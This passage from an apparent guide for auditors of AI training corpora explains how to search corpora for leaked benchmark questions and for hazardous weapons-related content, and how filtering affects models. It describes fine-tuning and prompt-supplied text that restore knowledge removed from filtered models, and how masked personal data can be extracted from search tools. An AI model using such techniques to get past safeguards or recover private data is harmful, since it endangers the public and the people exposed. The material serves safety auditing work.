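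The share of GSM8K questions found in the crawl was 0.7% in April, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches they examined to a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Someone had paired GSM8K questions with faulty solutions, without including the correct answers, to test whether models could spot the mistakes. If that dataset also accounts for the May figure, training on the May crawl would have exposed a model to about three quarters of the questions, mostly with wrong answers.

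An early version of the paper covered 46 TB of text and gave SQuAD as the worst case, at 40%. The published abstract gives 83 TB, with GSM8K as the worst case at 74.2%. SQuAD's result in DCLM-baseline hasn't changed, and the new maximum comes from one of the crawls in the larger collection. The SQuAD figure was weak evidence that test questions were in the corpus, because SQuAD's questions are about paragraphs from Wikipedia and the search looks for the paragraph. A dirty item therefore shows that a corpus contains a Wikipedia passage that the model is given to read during the test anyway.

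The sources also give different figures for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline. The paper's main table gives 5.0%, while Infini-gram mini's bulletin gives 0.4%. The bulletin is almost certainly right, because the paper's own detailed count is four dirty questions in 1,000.

Developers have trained models on the Pile and DCLM-baseline, but the 2025 crawls are raw data that a developer would normally filter before training, and might also check for known test questions to remove. The crawl figures therefore show what is available on the web, not the contamination rate of any particular model.

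### What the matching pages contain

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, classify every dirty item in three of the corpora to find out how many pages revealed the answer. The figures are percentages of the dirty items.

| The page contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, and the answer exactly as in the benchmark | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
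| The question, and the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| The question without the answer | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| Unrelated text that happens to match | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Question and answer therefore appear together in 64% to 85% of cases. The true share may be higher, because GPT-4o-mini received only one extract per item, containing the rarest matching string and 400 characters on each side. If a quiz page lists its answers at the bottom, the answer would often be outside the extract. The question and answer could also appear together on another page that was not in the extract.

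The questions reached the web by several routes. Some were there before the benchmark existed, such as the AIME problems, which a website for mathematics students publishes with solutions. A SWE-bench question, which asks a model to fix a real fault in a program, appeared on a site that records changes to software. One GPQA question appeared in a blog post that quoted it as a sample, with permission. Some of these routes don't apply to the auditor's unpublished questions, but if she adapted a question from a website, the original may already have been in the corpus.

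The results also depend heavily on the 80% threshold. In DCLM-baseline, 341 of 1,000 items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are suspicious and none are dirty. In each of the 2025 crawls, between 167 and 274 of LiveCodeBench's 880 programming problems are suspicious and none are dirty. The suspicious items could be edited copies, or they could be ordinary problems that share stock phrases. Someone would have to read them to find out, but Xu and colleagues classified only the dirty items. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the suspicious items before reporting that a benchmark is clean.

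### Requiring a match in one document

Elazar and colleagues used a different rule with WIMBD. They chose test sets whose examples have at least two inputs, such as two sentences for the model to compare. They counted an example as contaminated if all its inputs appeared in a single document, so phrases scattered over several documents don't count as a match. But because the search looks for complete inputs, a small edit is more likely to hide a copy than under the 50-character rule, which can still find the unedited parts.

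"What's In My Big Data?" started from a collection of 279 datasets and kept the 82 that could be downloaded automatically, had a test portion and had more than one input per example. It searched for these in the Pile, C4, RedPajama and OSCAR, another large collection of web text. Fifteen of the 82 had a contamination rate of at least 5% in one or more corpora. RedPajama was the most contaminated, with rates above 50% for eight of the fifteen and 100% for COPA, a test of cause and effect.

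Elazar and colleagues write that the other 67 do not appear in the corpora. But 67 is the number that fell below their 5% cut-off, so some may have had a few matches. The researchers describe their rates as an upper bound on exact-match contamination. The search ignores the correct answers, so an example can count as contaminated even if the document doesn't give its answer.

The two methods gave the same result for WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Elazar and colleagues found none of it in their four corpora, and Xu and colleagues found no dirty items in any of theirs. The rates for the other benchmarks are hard to compare because the two groups used different rules and mostly different corpora. A contamination rate means little unless the auditor also reports the rule for counting a question as contaminated.

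### Looking for texts the model has not read

An auditor may also want to show that a text is absent from the corpus. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) asked models to fill in missing events in the lives of people neglected in historical archives. The test would be invalid if the models had been trained on the records, which came from a digital archive of Black writing with 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. Much of the archive had appeared in print, but a sizeable part, including interviews and trial transcripts, had not circulated widely.

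They ran their main experiments on OLMo-2 because Ai2 has released its training data, and they searched that data for every sentence in the archive. WIMBD had no index of the OLMo-2 data, so they scanned the raw text. They counted a document as seen if its sentences had 100 or more matches in total. A little over a fifth of the archive, 4,499 documents, met this threshold.

A fixed threshold of 100 matching sentences makes long documents more likely to count as seen. If the training data contained one perfect copy of a 20-sentence letter, the letter would have only 20 matches and count as unseen, while a long play could reach 100 because its characters often say "Yes, sir." The seen documents average 6,700 tokens, compared with 1,900 for the others. That difference could partly reflect which texts people put online, but the threshold must account for some of it. Dividing the number of matching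 sentences by the total number of sentences, as Xu and colleagues do with strings, would have avoided the problem.

Sui and colleagues checked their labels against the model's behaviour. They gave OLMo-2 the first 20 sentences of 500 seen and 500 unseen documents and compared its continuations with the real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.301 for the seen documents and 0.278 for the unseen. The gap was largest just after the supplied text, as would be expected if the model had memorised the seen documents. This small difference supports the labels on average but doesn't show that any single document is labelled correctly.

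They then dropped every document labelled as seen. This removes some usable documents but reduces the risk of testing the model on documents it was trained on. An auditor with questions to spare could likewise discard the suspicious ones along with the dirty ones.

Even an unseen document can describe facts that the model learned elsewhere. Sui and colleagues therefore also searched the training data for the names of people in the archive and kept only those with fewer than 100 matches. After they removed names that the documents mentioned only in passing, 156 people remained. A model may also be able to answer an unseen question on a knowledge test because it learned the fact elsewhere. For example, any biology textbook could have taught it that DNA ligase joins DNA fragments. This isn't contamination, since the test is meant to measure such knowledge.

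### Where the search goes wrong

Very short questions can match by accident. Xu and colleagues found that "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue. The question is 28 characters long, shorter than a single 50-character string. Such cases made up at most 3.1% of the dirty items in the corpora they checked, but the share would be higher for a test of short questions. The auditor can add the answer options to the search, or read every match for her shortest questions.

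Missed copies are a bigger problem, because they go unnoticed. SoftMatcha 2 can recover some paraphrases, and searching for numbers and formulas on their own would catch translated problems like those in the Apertus instruction data. Neither method helps with a biology question translated into Korean. A score of zero therefore means that the search found no copy with nearly the same wording, and the auditor should report it that way.

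The search also covers only indexed data, and an index of pretraining data, like the Apertus one, leaves out instruction data. Instruction data is a likely place for test questions because it consists of questions with good answers. It is also far smaller than pretraining data, so an auditor who can get only one training stage searched thoroughly should consider choosing that one.

### Checking only some of the questions

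Searching for all 500 questions takes little computing, but the auditor may not want to show them all to the developer. She could instead pick 100 at random and search for those.

Suppose none of the 100 are in the corpus. If a share p of all her questions had leaked, the chance of picking 100 clean ones would be about (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so she can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% have leaked. Dividing 3 by the number of questions searched gives approximately the same limit, so 300 questions without a match would give a limit of about 1%.

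The formula assumes a very large pool of questions. This pool has only 500, and she has checked 100 of them, so the limit is slightly lower, at 13 leaked questions (2.6%). If she instead finds five matches among the 100, the 95% range for the whole pool is roughly 2% to 11%.

These limits apply only to leaks that the search can detect. If the search finds only half of the leaked questions because the rest have been reworded, the limit is about 6% when none of 100 questions has a match. The auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting reworded copies of unrelated questions in a small test corpus and counting how many the search finds.

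She also has to choose the questions at random. If she submits the 100 she least minds losing, perhaps because she has already shown them to colleagues, she learns little about the other 400.

### When contamination changes the score

A leaked question doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. When the Apertus team removed the samples that matched test questions from one set of instruction data, most scores barely moved. But *Evaluation Data Contamination in LLMs* (Singh et al., 2024) concluded that contamination may have a much larger effect than developers had reported when releasing their models, and that the effect varies with model size. Singh and colleagues compared several ways of flagging contaminated items, across 13 benchmarks and seven models, by checking whether the models did better on the flagged items. They found that the longest single match was a better guide than the total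 of all matches, which is a reason to doubt the 50-character score as a predictor of inflated results.

In this kind of comparison, the flagged questions may differ from the others in more than contamination. Questions that many websites have copied may also be easier or about better-known subjects. A cleaner method is to train models on corpora that differ only in how many copies of the test they contain.

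In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on educational web pages mixed with between 0 and 3,162 full copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The largest model had 344 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most earlier experiments of this kind used multiple-choice or classification tests. MATH requires a model to write out a solution, so a model that relies on memory has to reproduce dozens or even thousands of tokens without straying from the memorized solution.

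Up to 10 copies had little effect on the scores. They rose sharply at around 100 copies and reached the maximum with the most copies. But the benefit disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. On those versions the largest model never got more than 0.04% right, however many copies it had been trained on. They conclude that the models had memorised particular strings without learning any mathematics from them. That seems right for these models, but they could hardly do any mathematics to begin with, since the uncontaminated one also scored 0.04% or less. A model that can already solve half the problems might learn something useful from training on the rest, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

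The figure of 100 copies is also hard to apply to a commercial model. One copy of the test is about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up about 0.001%. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained for up to 16 times as long on fresh text, the heavily contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because the extra text made the copies a smaller share of the training data. But their larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and today's leading models are far larger still. Experiments on such small models can't show which effect is stronger at full scale.

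Even a single copy of the test had a measurable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the correct solutions, token by token, and fitted a curve to estimate the best result an uncontaminated model could achieve with unlimited computing. Almost all the models trained on one copy did better than that limit. The estimate extrapolates a long way from a few small models, so the exact limit isn't reliable. Still, the result shows that a model can retain something from a test without scoring noticeably higher on it. An auditor who finds one copy of a question in the corpus has evidence that the model was exposed to it, but only weak evidence that the model's score is wrong.

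Later training and test settings also affect the scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, models with fewer than 10 copies improved at predicting the test solutions, and those with more got worse. They suggest that the second group was forgetting what it had memorised. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of each token more random, also lowered scores, because a single wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. With 1,000 copies, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40, to the level of an uncontaminated model.

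An auditor who finds a match can reword the leaked questions, or change the numbers in them, and test the model again. She should make the same changes to some questions that didn't leak, since rewording can make any question harder. If the score drops only on the leaked questions, memorisation is the likely cause. She should also check the scoring program. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used one marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions wrong, an error that could easily hide the effect of contamination.

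She can also calculate the most that leaks could raise the model's score. If a fraction c of the questions leaked and the model would have answered a fraction a correctly without the leak, memorizing every leaked question adds c × (1 − a) to its score. For a model with a true score of 70%, a leak of 28.4%, the rate for MMLU in DCLM-baseline, could add up to 8.5 percentage points. A leak of 3%, the upper limit when 100 questions are checked and none match, could add at most 0.9 points. These limits assume that a leaked question doesn't help the model with other questions, for example by teaching it the style of the test or the answers to similar questions.

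## Searching for hazardous content

An auditor can cut a test question into pieces and look them up because she knows its exact wording. When she searches for hazardous content, she is looking for a type of text and can't know in advance what words an example will use. A method for making a nerve agent could appear in a patent, a forum post or a scanned manual, in any language. Its writer could refer to the substance by a chemical name, trade name, formula or abbreviation.

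Harmless documents often use the same words as hazardous ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) note in *Mark, Don't Erase* that hazardous knowledge and the legitimate expertise around it share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A safety data sheet, a history of the First World War and a set of instructions may all name the same chemical. Two numbers therefore describe how well a search works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous documents that the search flags.

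### Term lists

The simplest method is to write a list of suspicious terms and look up each one, as the outside evaluator did in the EleutherAI and OpenMined trial. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus index this way, using two existing lists of slurs, obscenities and other offensive words, and a third list of 17 chemical terms that they compiled from a book on chemical weapons. The table shows how many documents, in millions, contain at least one term from each list.

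| Language | Slurs and discriminatory words | Obscene words | Chemical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,245.8 | 661.6 | 2.96 |
| French | 16.8 | 202.5 | 0.12 |
| German | 9.9 | 14.9 | 0.58 |
| Italian | 1.6 | 18.5 | 0.23 |

They also searched for the chemical terms in Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese and Serbo-Croatian, and found between 40,000 and 220,000 documents in each.

The English web index holds about 5.3 billion documents, judging by the speed and duration of the build. Nearly a quarter contain a word from the first list, and about one in 1,800 contains a chemical term. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues say that most of these uses are ordinary. The most common matches for the first list include everyday words for dying and killing, and the most common chemicals are widely known substances that people mostly mention for harmless reasons. Removing every document with such words would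 badly damage a model trained on the rest.

Another problem with the French figure for obscene words is that it may well include pages in other languages, since the build figures list the European languages together. Three terms account for 189.6 million of the matches. One is also the Spanish and Italian word for "with", and another is the German word for "please".

The chemical results are more informative for rare terms. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues identify terms they consider unequivocally connected to making chemical weapons, and report substantial counts for them outside English. An auditor who searched only in English would miss those documents. The counts cover documents that name a substance, and the team doesn't report how many of them explain how to make it.

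The experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that such indexes can "ensure previously inaccessible jailbreak-agnostic LLM safety", meaning safety that holds whatever prompt an attacker tries. The team counted terms but didn't remove any documents and retrain the model to see whether it became safer. The index also leaves out much of the training data, and a search for the 17 terms would miss any instructions that avoid them. The team's own evidence also counts against the claim, since Apertus does well on tests of toxic output despite all the offensive words in its corpus. The index is better seen as a way to find documents that someone should read.

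A longer list of terms catches more but also flags more harmless text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on weapons-related biology. They kept the 6,178 terms that occurred mainly or often in those papers and less in general biology papers. The list still includes "bioinformatics" and "t4 dna ligase", so they flagged a document only if it contained at least two of the terms.

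On labelled test documents, this list had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on a test set made from scientific papers, and 44% on one that also included ordinary web pages. Even 44% overstates how precise the list would be on a real corpus, because more than a third of the test documents were of the kind it was meant to find. The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the real pretraining corpus, or about 35 million. A classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept those it scored as more likely than not to be relevant, which was about one in nine.

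### Weighted keywords, classifiers and search by meaning

A keyword list treats all its terms alike, although the name of a rare precursor is a better clue to hazardous content than the word "reaction". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is a standard way to weight the terms. For each search term, it multiplies the number of times the term occurs in a document by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the term. It then adds up the results to get the document's score.

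In a corpus of 10 million documents, a chemical name that appears in 100 of them has a weight of 5 (using base-10 logarithms). "Reaction", if it appears in a million, has a weight of 1, and a word that appears in every document has a weight of 0. A page that names the chemical twice and uses "reaction" three times scores 13.

Ranking by TF-IDF puts the most promising documents first, but a high score reflects a term's rarity and repetition, not danger. A safety sheet that names the chemical ten times would outrank instructions that name it once and then call it "the product". Like a plain list of terms, TF-IDF also misses documents that use a synonym or another language.

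A trained classifier can take more of the text into account. It learns from documents that people or other models have labelled as hazardous or harmless, and gives each new document a score. The auditor or developer sets the threshold score above which a document is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a model to write some by answering harmful and harmless science questions. A large model that followed a written definition of harm scored best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and a perfect score is 1.) A much smaller model fine-tuned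 on labelled examples scored 0.94 and needed little enough computation to run on the whole corpus.

The ranking changed on real data. Chen and colleagues had the large model recheck the documents that the small one had flagged, and removed only those that both models flagged. The model they trained on the remaining data did slightly better on harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. An auditor who relies on a developer's figures for a classifier should therefore ask what kind of documents it was tested on.

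O'Brien and colleagues faced a similar problem because their labelled examples were almost all scientific papers. They had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles, so that the classifier would also learn to recognise the content in those forms. They also split long documents into sections and flagged the whole document if any section scored above the threshold.

Models can learn even from short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. A classifier that scores whole documents can overlook a hazardous paragraph in a long, harmless text. Rathi and Radford's classifier instead scores each token in its context.

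An auditor can also search by meaning, which is often called dense retrieval. A language model computes one vector for each passage, whereas SoftMatcha 2 uses one for each word, and the auditor retrieves the passages closest to an example. This can find text that shares no words with the example, including text in another language if the model was trained on both. But harmless passages on the same subject can also be close to the example, so a guide to treating chemical burns may rank as high as a recipe for a dangerous chemical. The auditor also needs an example of the hazardous text, which she may not be allowed to have.

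Elazar and colleagues mention dense retrieval as an alternative to the inverted index in WIMBD but didn't try it. Storage would be manageable, since a vector of 1,000 two-byte numbers for each of the example corpus's 15 billion documents would take 30 TB. The larger obstacle is running a model over the whole corpus, which a classifier also requires. O'Brien and colleagues' complete filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, a type of processor used to train AI models, for roughly 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 41 days on the same machines. The run was this fast only because the term list had already ruled out more than 90% of the documents, so the classifier didn't have to process them. An index could do the term matching almost immediately.

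### Why most flagged documents are harmless

Suppose an auditor runs a classifier on 10 million documents, of which 1 in 100,000 is hazardous. The classifier catches 90% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

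Recall is 90%, but precision is 0.09%, so someone would have to read about 1,100 flagged documents to find each hazardous one. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take nearly 1,700 hours.

The same classifier would score very well on a typical test. If half the test documents were hazardous, its precision would be 99% and its F1 would be 0.94, the same F1 that Chen and colleagues report for their small model. Its precision is much lower in the corpus only because harmless documents there outnumber hazardous ones by 100,000 to one.

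The total number of flagged documents is also almost useless to the auditor. If the corpus contained no hazardous documents, the classifier would flag 100,000 instead of 100,089. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would change the total by 5,000, so the auditor couldn't tell the two cases apart. If a developer offers only the total, the auditor should also ask for someone to read a random sample of the flagged documents. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about one hazardous document on average, and would have a 41% chance of containing none.

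A second classifier can reduce the number of documents to read. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, both would flag 81 hazardous documents and about 1,000 harmless ones, which is a reasonable number to read. In practice, the two classifiers are likely to misclassify some of the same documents, such as safety sheets, so the improvement would be smaller.

Recall is harder to check, because the missed documents are among the 9.9 million that nobody reads. A random sample of 10,000 of these would probably contain none of the ten. The auditor could plant known examples in a test corpus, as she can with test questions. Given what happened with Anthropic's synthetic documents, the examples should be real ones in varied styles and languages.

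### Counting personal data and toxic text

Elazar and colleagues also used WIMBD to count personal data in ten corpora. They searched for text in the form of an e-mail address, phone number or IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet), then read 100 random matches of each type in each corpus to estimate the share that were correct.

| Corpus | E-mail addresses | Precision | Phone numbers | Precision | IP addresses | Precision |
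|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4-en (web pages) | 201 million | 92% | 4 billion | 66% | 97.8 million | 44% |
| RedPajama | 35.2 million | 100% | 70.2 million | 94% | 1.1 million | 30% |
| The Pile | 19.8 million | 43% | 38 million | 65% | 4 million | 48% |
| The Stack (code) | 4.3 million | 53% | 45.4 million | 9% | 4.4 million | 55% |

The counts are extrapolated from this check and appear to exclude the estimated false matches. In two corpora of scientific papers where precision was zero, the count is also zero.

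The same pattern can work well in one corpus and badly in another. Almost every e-mail match in RedPajama was a real address, but fewer than half of those in the Pile were, and nine out of ten phone number matches in the code corpus were something else. An auditor therefore can't measure precision on a public corpus and assume that it holds for a private one. With only 100 matches checked, a precision of 66% could be about nine points too high or too low. Precision also doesn't measure how many addresses the search missed because someone wrote them as "name at example dot com".

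Toxic language has no fixed form, so Elazar and colleagues measured it with both a classifier and a list of terms. The classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, and the list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. Since the classifier never flagged less than 1%, it must have flagged at least 100 times as many documents as the list in the corpus where the list flagged 0.01%. At least one of the two is a poor measure for that corpus. Weapons information is probably far rarer than toxic language, so disagreements this large could make a count of it meaningless unless people read the matches.

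### What happens when developers remove the flagged documents

Chen and colleagues tested whether the flagged documents matter by training pairs of models from scratch, one with those documents and one without, on the same total number of documents. They tested the models on WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores on general knowledge and code did not drop significantly. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above guessing, which they describe as a 33% reduction.

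O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, got a larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web pages, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and instructions. They used unfiltered data for some models, and for others they filtered the data with the term list alone or with the term list followed by the classifier.

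They also made the biology part of WMDP harder to guess, since always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time. In one version, they removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, they hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Filter on web pages | Filter on final 50 billion tokens | Options shown | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
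|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list | List and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, perhaps because they could still use clues in the wording. Building and running the most compute-intensive filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model.

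Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed medical tokens from the training data, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters became more effective as the models grew. The models also scored close to chance on two medical exams.

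None of this stops a model from learning the material later. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. That is a large improvement, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one such run costs only about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to obtain. They note that creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000.

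Maiwald and colleagues found the same weakness in models trained on protein sequences rather than language. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This made the models, especially the largest ones, worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, although most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance for at most about $80.

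A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped them from doing so. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien has written separately that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution.

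### Combining a search with a capability test

These experiments help an auditor interpret a search alongside a test of what the model can do.

| Search result | Test result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions found | Model answers correctly | It had the material and learned from it |
| Instructions found | Model refuses or fails | Training hides the knowledge, or the model never absorbed it |
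| Nothing found | Model answers correctly | The search missed something, or the model worked it out from general science |
| Nothing found | Model refuses or fails | It probably lacks the knowledge, but could still acquire it |

Finding hazardous documents doesn't prove that the model will use them. Lee and colleagues keep hazardous sentences in the training data but mark them with a special token, then train the model to give hazardous answers only when that token is present and to refuse otherwise. Without the token, their models got about 18% of hazardous questions right, while keeping 93% of their score on general knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use unwanted text to weaken the model, repeatedly adjusting it during pretraining on filtered data to make medical text less likely. Their billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical text as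 a model that had only had its data filtered. A search of everything used in training would find the medical text in both cases.

An auditor who can fine-tune the model can investigate whether it fails a test of hazardous knowledge despite having trained on the material. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text with no special connection to biological weapons. Models protected only by circuit breaking quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, while models trained on filtered data didn't. Recovery after harmless fine-tuning would suggest that the model already had the knowledge.

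A search that finds nothing can be strong evidence that a corpus contains no hazardous documents, if somebody has read everything the search flagged. With a recall of 90%, the chance of missing both of two hazardous documents would be only 1% if the misses were independent. But misses are often correlated; for example, a classifier that can't process Serbo-Croatian will miss every hazardous document in that language. The auditor therefore needs a recall estimate for each language and document type that matters to her.

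A developer's statement that it removed harmful content is a poor substitute for such a search. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for "harmful content" that covers personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and leaves detection of individual harms to future versions. Even a thorough filter may not prevent a model from piecing together dangerous knowledge from ordinary science. Anthropic, describing an experimental method for restricting access to dangerous knowledge, acknowledges that some of this knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

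## Offering search in place of the data, and what the answers give away

A developer that has indexed its corpus could let auditors search it without giving them a copy. The most restrictive search page would return only a count for each string. A less restrictive one would also show a short extract around each match, which an auditor needs to tell whether a page contains the answer to her question as well as the question itself. The developer could also publish a small file, called a filter, that she could download and use to check whether a string is in the corpus without sending her questions to anyone. Researchers have built all of these, but not for the corpus of a closed commercial model.

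### Search pages over restricted text

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of offering search in place of the data. The BigScience research project collected ROOTS, a 1.6 TB corpus in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, to train its BLOOM model. BigScience had made agreements with some of the data's custodians, and it gives the full corpus only to researchers who apply to join its data organisation, but anyone can use the search page.

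The page shows at most 128 words of a document at a time, with a link to the original where one is available. For exact searches it also gives the total number of matches. Users can report results that they think infringe someone's privacy or copyright. An extract that long is about five times the length of the DNA ligase question, so it would often show whether the answer appears next to the question. Piktus and colleagues report that a search has already shown that BLOOM shouldn't be tested on XNLI, a multilingual benchmark, because of contamination.

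BigScience removed personal details from one large set of web pages before training BLOOM, but the stored copy still contains them, so the server covers personal details in search results with coloured labels. Users can see that a page contained personal details but usually can't read them.

This masking may be easy to get round. Piktus and colleagues suggest that people search for their own details to find out whether ROOTS contains them, so the search probably runs on the unmasked text. If so, someone who knows the words before a masked phone number could search for those words followed by each possible first digit, see which one matches, and repeat for each remaining digit. Finding a ten-digit number this way would take at most 100 searches, compared with up to ten billion if they guessed the whole number at once.

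The more recent *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) indexes 1.36 billion news articles, or about 1.19 trillion tokens, that Common Crawl collected between August 2016 and April 2026. Because publishers hold the copyright, the team at the University of Graz in Austria gives the full text only to researchers who state their institution and purpose. The paper describes a public search interface that returns pointers to the matching articles instead of their text. Researchers can define a dataset by exchanging lists of these pointers, without sending each other the articles.

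The team also had to restrict part of the search service. One of the makers writes in the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* that the tool for assembling a set of articles by keyword worked only on the campus network while they sought clearance under the university's cybersecurity policies. Meanwhile, the public charts ran on a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer, with an external hard drive. The dataset's page, the University of Graz's *INFINI-NEWS Corpus*, advertises a public interface that doesn't require an access key, so the team may since have received clearance.

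### A filter that shows only whether a string is present

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, propose that developers publish a compact record of their training data that anyone can use to check for a given text. Theirs is a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that works like this:

1. Start with a row of m bits, all set to 0.
2. Put each string of the corpus through k hash functions. A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random, in this case a position in the row. Set the bits at those k positions to 1.
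3. To check a string, work out its k positions. If any of those bits is 0, the string isn't in the filter. If all of them are 1, it probably is, although other strings may have set the same bits.

A Bloom filter therefore never misses a string that it holds, but it sometimes reports one that it doesn't. Storing n strings means setting a bit kn times, and the chance that a particular bit escapes every time is about e^(−kn/m). A false match occurs when all k bits of a new string happen to be 1:

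false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per string (m/n = 10) and 7 hash functions, each bit has a 50.3% chance of being 1, so the false-positive rate is 0.503^7, or about 0.8%.

Marone and Van Durme cut the Pile into non-overlapping strings of 50 characters and stored them in a filter at about 14 bits each. The filter takes 27 GB, about 3% of the corpus's size. Its intended false-positive rate is 0.1%, and they measured 0.07% on newspaper articles too recent to be in the Pile. The 73 TB example corpus would need a filter of about 2.6 TB.

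The person checking a text doesn't know where the stored strings begin, so the program looks up every 50-character stretch of the text, moving one character at a time. If the corpus contains an exact copy of a passage of at least 99 characters, at least one stretch will match. A long copied document produces a chain of matches 50 characters apart, which is very unlikely to occur by chance. In a small test with passages from the Pile and from recent newspapers, the filter told the two apart perfectly, in about 1/700 of the time a text search engine took. It also found a complete document from a 2020 translation benchmark in the Pile.

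Short test questions are harder to check. The 127-character DNA ligase question has 78 stretches to look up. An exact copy in the corpus would produce only one or two matches, but even with no copy there is a 7.5% chance of at least one false match. If all 500 of the auditor's questions were this long and none had leaked, about 38 would still appear to have leaked. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would lower that to less than one on average, but would enlarge the filter for the example corpus to about 4.4 TB.

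Small edits also make the filter miss matches more often than a full index does. If a page has "fresh" where the question has "new", a full index still finds seven of the question's 15 strings. The filter finds a match only if one of its stored strings falls entirely within the unchanged text, which happens 72% of the time.

The developers of an open code-writing model used both methods. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a 26 GB filter for a quick first check of whether generated code is copied from the model's training data, and a full search index for following up any matches.

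Marone and Van Durme suggest that the developer of a closed model such as ChatGPT could also publish a filter, since it contains only hashes of some strings. The auditor could then check all 500 questions on her own computer without the developer seeing them. But the developer couldn't limit how many guesses people made, and Marone and Van Durme acknowledge that hashing gives little protection when there are few possibilities. Someone who knows the text on both sides of a four-digit code could work out where the stored strings begin and then try all 10,000 codes. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they would get the right code along with about ten wrong ones. At the lower rate that short test questions require, they would probably get only the right one.

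Recovering text that the attacker doesn't already mostly know is much harder, because she has to guess the next 50 characters at once. But a publisher could check its own articles against the filter, so a developer that keeps its corpus private for fear of copyright claims is unlikely to release a filter.

### Rebuilding the text from the answers

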